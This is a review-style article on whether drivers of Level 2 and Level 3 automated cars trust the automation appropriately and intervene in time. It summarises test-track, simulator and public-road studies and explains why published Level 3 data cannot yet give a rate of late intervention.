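In 2023, researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford published *Do you trust me?*, an experiment in which drivers did not need to intervene. They recruited 36 members of the public aged 30 to 75. Each spent about two hours on public roads in a Wizard-of-Oz car, switching between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The participants then drove onto a test track, where the car followed another vehicle at 45 mph (20 m/s) in Level 3 mode.

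A cardboard box lay in the lane. When the test car was about 78 metres away, the hidden driver either braked to a stop about 9 metres short of the box or swerved round it. The vehicle in front did the opposite, which revealed the box without risking a collision between the two vehicles. The researchers aimed for an acceleration of about 0.3 g (3 m/s²), which is firm but well within what a car can do.

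Of the 34 people with usable video, 22 were looking ahead just before the manoeuvre. Most people looked towards the box or the other vehicle once the manoeuvre began. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, but only two took over, one in each type of manoeuvre, and neither intervention was dangerous. Both had been looking ahead, and both pressed the brake between 2 and 3 seconds after the manoeuvre started. One then steered round the box and stopped in the next lane. The other followed much the same path as the car would have taken.

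The researchers conclude that most participants trusted the car, but they didn't ask participants about trust. They had told participants that a second experimenter in the back had a full set of controls and could take over in a safety situation. Some people may have kept their hands in their laps because they trusted that experimenter.

The nine who reached for the wheel but didn't take over may have wanted to intervene and held back, or they may have prepared to act in case the car failed. The second would be close to ideal behaviour for a Level 3 driver, but the two look the same on video.

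### Justified and unjustified trust

In the two experiments without a takeover request, most people watched the obstacle, and some in one experiment and nearly all in the other let the car continue. Whether this was safe depended on how the car responded.

| Experiment | What the car did | Reason to rely on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, Level 2 | Carried on towards the obstacle | 30 minutes of faultless driving, despite warnings about objects in the lane | 21 of 76 crashed |
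| Pipkorn and colleagues, Level 3 with a request | Handed over control | None after the request | All 33 took over and avoided the obstacle |
| *Do you trust me?*, Level 3 | Braked or swerved in time | It was visibly avoiding the box | 32 of 34 left it alone, and nobody crashed |

The Swedish drivers who crashed were not justified in trusting the car, even before the crash. They knew it might miss an object in the lane, and the longer it failed to respond, the less likely it was to respond at all. The American drivers had good reason to trust the car once it began to brake or swerve. Before that, they had little more evidence than the Swedish drivers did, just a couple of hours in which nothing had gone wrong. The safe outcome doesn't show that they would have noticed a failure.

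A driver can often wait briefly to see what the car does and still stop safely. Waiting 1 second would have been safe in both the American and Swedish experiments, but waiting 2 seconds would have been safe only in the American one. If the American car had done nothing at 78 metres, a driver who began braking 2 seconds later would have had about 38 metres left and needed to brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop. The Swedish drivers had only 60 metres when the obstacle reappeared. Braking 1 second later would have required 5 m/s², but braking 2 seconds later would have required 10 m/s², which is too much.

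A better test would use one type of car and randomly vary whether it responds to the obstacle. Drivers who trust the car appropriately would leave it alone when it brakes and intervene promptly when it doesn't. Drivers who trust it too much would wait in both cases, and those who trust it too little would intervene in both.

Trust that is justified at one level may also carry over to another. Some cars offer both Level 2 and Level 3, and a driver who has watched the car swerve round an obstacle in Level 3 mode might expect it to do the same in Level 2. *Do you trust me?* recommends testing whether this happens.

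All these experiments were short. Half an hour was enough for many drivers to become dangerously trusting of the car, and months of faultless driving might make this worse. But an owner would also see the car make small mistakes and might learn when not to rely on it.

The tests were also unusually safe. The obstacles were a balloon car, a stuffed bag and a cardboard box, the tracks had no other traffic, and experimenters sat in the car. Participants may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt, which would make them more willing to wait. In the Swedish experiment, about 27% of drivers hit the stationary car and 28% hit the bag, so a sensible choice to run over a bag can't explain the results.

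The next lane was also empty, so drivers had no reason to fear swerving into someone. That fear may make drivers reluctant to take over, and it is missing in simulators too.

All the participants in the Swedish experiments that Pipkorn analysed worked for Volvo Cars, although none developed automated driving or worked as a test driver. They may have trusted their employer's car more than other people would, or known more about its limits. The American participants were members of the public with an average age of 54, so differences between the two sets of results may partly reflect who took part.

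The Swedish Level 2 drivers and the American participants each faced only one emergency, which was unexpected, so practice can't have improved their responses as it does in many simulator experiments.

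## Studies on public roads and the record of cars on sale

Public roads have real traffic, unlike test tracks, but researchers can't stage emergencies on them, such as sending a car toward a broken-down van to see whether the driver brakes. Road studies can show where drivers look, how they respond to a take-over request and when they take over unasked, but they show little about late intervention in an emergency. Records from cars on sale could eventually fill this gap, but so far there are too few Level 3 cars and too few published figures.

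### Driving assessors who kept watching

Drivers readily took over in a Dutch experiment reported in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026). The experiment put eight professional driving assessors in a Wizard-of-Oz car in real traffic jams in November 2024. The assessors train new driving examiners, so their behaviour suggests what a licensing authority might want from a Level 3 driver.

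Each assessor sat in the back with a mock steering wheel and pedals, facing a screen with a live view of the road. A hidden professional driver did all the driving. The simulated system worked at up to 60 km/h, and the assessors were free to look away while it was on. They took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel, and thought aloud throughout.

The assessors received 54 non-urgent take-over requests and 34 urgent ones, four of which escalated a non-urgent request. They also took control 43 times without being asked. This part of the drive lasted 73 minutes on average, so they received a new request about every 7 minutes and took control unasked about every 14.

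Most of the assessors kept checking their mirrors and the traffic while the automation was on. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. Takeover requests with no visible cause puzzled the assessors, but they didn't dismiss them as false alarms. One assessor saw no reason for a request and took over anyway.

Assessors often made the 43 unrequested takeovers because the car was driving too slowly or leaving a gap that might annoy other people, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of dangers spotted early. They also had to take over before an exit because the system couldn't follow the navigation. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that two of the four experimenters let situations escalate more often, for example by allowing a large gap to open ahead, which led to many of these takeovers.

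The assessors also had little reason to fear making things worse. They knew that the automation was simulated, and the professional driver carried on driving when they "took over", so a badly judged takeover could not have caused a crash.

The researchers used a large language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to find themes in the transcripts, then checked the quotations against the recordings. They asked it for "human requirements during transitions of control", which may be why the resulting themes include continuous supervision as a requirement and not just a habit. The counts of takeovers don't depend on this analysis.

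### Whether ordinary drivers would watch as closely

Some of the assessors doubted that other people would behave as they did. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Having to think aloud may also have kept the assessors attentive. The frequent requests may have had the same effect, since it can be easier to keep watching than to look away and back again every few minutes.

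The drive may also have been too short for the drivers to relax. Omozik, Yang and colleagues observed 41 people using a Wizard-of-Oz car in traffic and distinguished a phase of initial contact with the automation from a phase of familiarisation. Most of an owner's time with the car will come after both phases.

Drivers without this training looked away much more in a Swedish experiment. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, analysed videos of 30 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. They drove on a ring road in Gothenburg with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. The Wizard-of-Oz car simulated automated driving for four to six minutes at a time and then asked them to take over. The researchers compare the system to Level 4, but the drivers had Level 3 duties, since they could look away as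 long as they responded to take-over requests.

| | Driving manually | Automation on |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of time looking at the road ahead | 75% | 41% |
| Glances away lasting more than 2 seconds | 2% | 38% |
| Longest glance away | 3.6 seconds | About 5 minutes |

The takeover request drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When it sounded, 37% were looking ahead. One second later only 8% were, because most had looked down at the message on the instrument display. They had six seconds to switch off the automation and typically spent about a third of that time looking ahead. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving, and a car at 80 km/h travels 333 metres in that time.

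The 15-second figure describes when the group as a whole was looking at the road as much as usual. Some drivers would have noticed a van much sooner, so the figure doesn't mean that a driver needs 15 seconds before they can brake for one. A driver who misses the van in those seconds because they are reading a message isn't reluctant to take over, and a simpler message or one projected onto the windscreen might help them more than a reminder of their duties.

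Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, studied how people carried out the takeover. Their study, also on public roads, gave 30 drivers four requests each and seems to be based on the same drives. Every driver switched off the automation within 10 seconds. In 72% of cases they looked at the instrument display before putting their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator, though the order and timing of these actions varied. If these were the same drives, some drivers may have taken longer than the six seconds they were given.

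Nobody in these drives refused a request to take over, but the requests came at planned places with no emergency ahead. The person driving from the back seat was also partly visible. The researchers had introduced him as a safety supervisor, which may have made people more comfortable looking away.

### Drivers who misunderstood the car

A driver can also fail to take over while trying to do what the car requires. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reports this from a study of 16 members of the public on a highway near Gothenburg in September 2022. The modified Volvo offered a real Level 2 system at all times and a simulated Level 3 system on some stretches, for about 16 minutes in total. The researchers had explained both systems to the drivers beforehand.

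They sorted the drivers' errors into three types.

| Error | Cases | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: not doing what the car asked | 2 | 2 |
| Commission: doing something inappropriate or unnecessary | 37 | 5 |
| Mode confusion: being wrong or unsure about which system was on or available | 25 | 8 |

Reluctance does not seem to explain either of the two omissions. The drivers responded to the request by adjusting their hands on the wheel, because they thought they had been holding it wrongly, but they needed to press two buttons to take over. They had mistaken a Level 3 take-over request for the kind of reminder a Level 2 car gives. A recording that showed only whether the automation had been switched off would have made them look unwilling to drive.

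Most errors of commission reflected too much confidence in the car. People tried to turn on Level 3 where it wasn't available, in some cases because they had read that such systems work in cities. A few repeatedly tried to override the steering. Novakazi and colleagues counted any action that the system didn't require as this type of error, which could include a cautious but unnecessary takeover. The 37 cases therefore don't measure dangerous interference, and they came from only five people.

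Mode confusion led some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise the Level 3 system as if it were Level 2. One said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time," although Level 3 was supposed to relieve him of supervision. Others let go of the wheel in Level 2, which is more dangerous because they might not be watching the road.

Each driver used two displays, one of them redesigned to explain the driver's responsibilities better. Errors of commission were about as common with the new display (18) as with the old one (19). Novakazi and colleagues attribute the errors to beliefs the drivers already held. The study had too few drivers, and each used the displays too briefly, to rule out a modest improvement.

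The study also can't provide a failure rate for take-over requests. Two of the 16 drivers made an error of omission, but the published results don't give the number of requests the group received.

### What changes with repeated use

*L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, summarises eight additional studies from L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated cars on public roads. Three of them examined repeated use of a motorway system: one in a simulator, one in a Wizard-of-Oz car and one during the project's road tests. Over several drives, people liked the automation and came to trust it more.

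Drivers may watch the road less as they come to trust the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues, whose gaze study L3Pilot helped to fund, cite a 2021 simulator experiment in which people used the automation in six sessions on different days. Participants' trust rose and they looked at the road less, but the researchers found no change in how they reacted to takeover situations. In the Gothenburg study, drivers typically looked ahead 57% of the time before their first request and between 25% and 34% before the later ones. Individuals differed so much that this drop could be due to chance, and an hour's drive is too short to show the effects of long-term use.

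Practice seems to make the takeover itself quicker. In *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023), by Dillmann and colleagues, 21 people drove a Wizard-of-Oz Level 3 car on a German commuter motorway for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that drivers took over faster in later drives, both in this study and in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, by Rydström, Mullaart and Novakazi. Rydström and colleagues conclude that people need several takeovers before they can take over with ease. They also saw most participants start to do other things as they gained experience.

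These changes could have opposite effects on safety. A practised owner should find the buttons more quickly when the car requests a takeover. But if the car fails without warning, that owner may be less likely to be watching the road and more likely to assume that the car has detected any hazard ahead. The requests on these drives were routine, so the studies show that people learned the procedure but don't show whether they became better at avoiding a crash.

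Metz and colleagues call for more research into whether automated driving affects how people drive immediately after they take back control.

### Takeovers for comfort

Some of the Dutch assessors took over simply because they would have driven differently. Schwager and colleagues call such interventions voluntary, while Lu classifies them as optional. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) shows how common they can be when there is no danger.

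The Level 1 system controlled only the speed. It used a map to slow down for bends and never exceeded the speed limit. Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove a winding country road with it in a moving simulator. They could press the accelerator or brake, or change the set speed, at any time.

In the ordinary version of the system, one of these adjustments was in effect for 55% of the driving time. The drivers were mostly correcting a car that slowed too early or took bends at a speed they didn't like, rather than responding to hazards. The 55% includes all the time that a changed set speed remained in force, while pedal presses took up 22% of the driving time.

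Schwager and colleagues then tested a version that learned from these corrections. When a driver pressed a pedal, the program applied the correction up to three seconds earlier the next time, on the assumption that the driver had reacted late. It also chose a speed roughly halfway between the driver's and its own, to allow for overreaction. If the car had slowed to 70 km/h where the driver held 80, it would next drive at about 75. Adjustments fell to 23% of the driving time, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the car.

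The same problem would arise in records from a Level 3 car. Braking because the driver prefers a longer gap would look much the same as braking because the car has failed to detect a van. Counting both as responses to danger would make drivers seem far more ready to intervene than they are. A driver who overrides the car ten times a day out of preference may still freeze when they have to swerve between a van and a motorcyclist.

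To separate voluntary from mandatory interventions, researchers need to know what was happening on the road and what the car would have done next. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program learned to tell the two apart in recordings of real driving, but that work also involved a speed-control system.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Bazilinskyy and colleagues based their display on two commercial Level 3 systems, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot. By the time their paper appeared in May 2026, some carmakers had paused Level 3, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems worked. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite February 2026 articles about BMW dropping Level 3 from the updated 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz changing its approach in the new S-Class, and an August 2025 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Stellantis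 had shelved its Level 3 programme.

These are press reports, and at least some of the pauses may be temporary. Carmakers have talked of bringing Level 3 back or going straight to Level 4. Cars already sold with Level 3 may also still be in use, so Level 3 driving could continue even if new sales ended.

Mercedes-Benz is expanding at Level 2. It plans to offer hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on German motorways from the end of 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). Selected owners in California can join an early-access programme in December 2026 (Bierenkoven, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*). The driver must supervise the car throughout. Some of the Gothenburg drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 because they had misunderstood that level. Owners of these Mercedes cars will be allowed to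 let go, which could make it even harder to remember that they still have to supervise.

China is introducing Level 3 mostly through trials. The industry ministry approved the first two models, the Arcfox Alpha S and the Deepal SL03, in December 2025. Sina Auto's *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布* (2026) describes one as suited to city congestion and the other to fast roads, with trials in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing. The Arcfox fleet began driving on set routes, including an airport expressway in Beijing, in January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026).

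More companies are preparing to follow, although a test permit does not make a Level 3 car available to ordinary buyers. In October 2026, Volkswagen said it had received a permit to test Level 3 cars on roads in Hefei and aimed to have the technology ready by 2027. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) also reports that the ministry is working on a second batch of approvals. BYD has a permit for tests at up to 120 km/h and has put several cars on the road, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

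Level 2 is far more common than Level 3. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had it, according to a ministry official quoted by Xinhua. Most of drivers' real-world experience with automation will therefore continue to come from Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road.

### Why there is no rate of late intervention

The permits and mileage figures don't show whether any Level 3 driver has crashed after failing to respond. Even a complete list of such crashes wouldn't show how often drivers intervene late. To calculate that rate, researchers need to know how many times drivers had to intervene and how many of those interventions were late.

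Distance driven is a poor substitute for the number of take-over requests. Suppose one car model makes 100 requests in 100,000 km and its drivers respond late to 1% of them, which is one late response. Another makes 1,000 requests over the same distance and its drivers respond late to 0.5%, which is five. The second model has five times as many late responses per kilometre, although its drivers are half as likely to respond late to a given request.

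The distances are also too short to show how often missed takeovers cause crashes. Even if the Arcfox fleet had covered its 150,000 km without such a crash, the true rate could statistically still be as high as one every 50,000 km, which would be very dangerous. The published distance covers all the fleet's road operations, and the automation may have been off for some of it. The number of cars sold is an even weaker guide, because an owner whose system works only in motorway traffic jams may hardly use it.

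The figures also come from narrow operating conditions, which limits where they apply. A driver in a jam at 50 km/h has more time to take over, and travels less far while doing so, than one at 120 km/h, so a good record in jams would be weak evidence about faster driving. Fleet drivers on a few set routes may also know where they are likely to have to take over.

Crash reports are also incomplete. In 2021, the American road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automation had been on shortly beforehand. The reports group Levels 3 to 5 together, so anyone studying Level 3 has to separate its crashes from those of driverless taxis. They don't include the total distance driven, the number of requests that drivers answered, or late interventions that avoided a crash by luck. The best-known official investigations of drivers who didn't intervene, such as the American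 one into Tesla's Autopilot, concern Level 2.

Some of the missing data should already exist inside the cars. United Nations Regulation 157 requires an approved car to record when the automation is switched on or off, when it makes a take-over request and when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. If manufacturers published totals from these records, along with the distance driven in Level 3, researchers could work out how often drivers miss a request and how long they take to respond when they don't miss it.

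Researchers still couldn't count silent failures from the cars' own records, because a car that doesn't detect a van records no hazard. To find those cases, they would need video of the road, plus interviews to learn whether the drivers had hesitated to take over.
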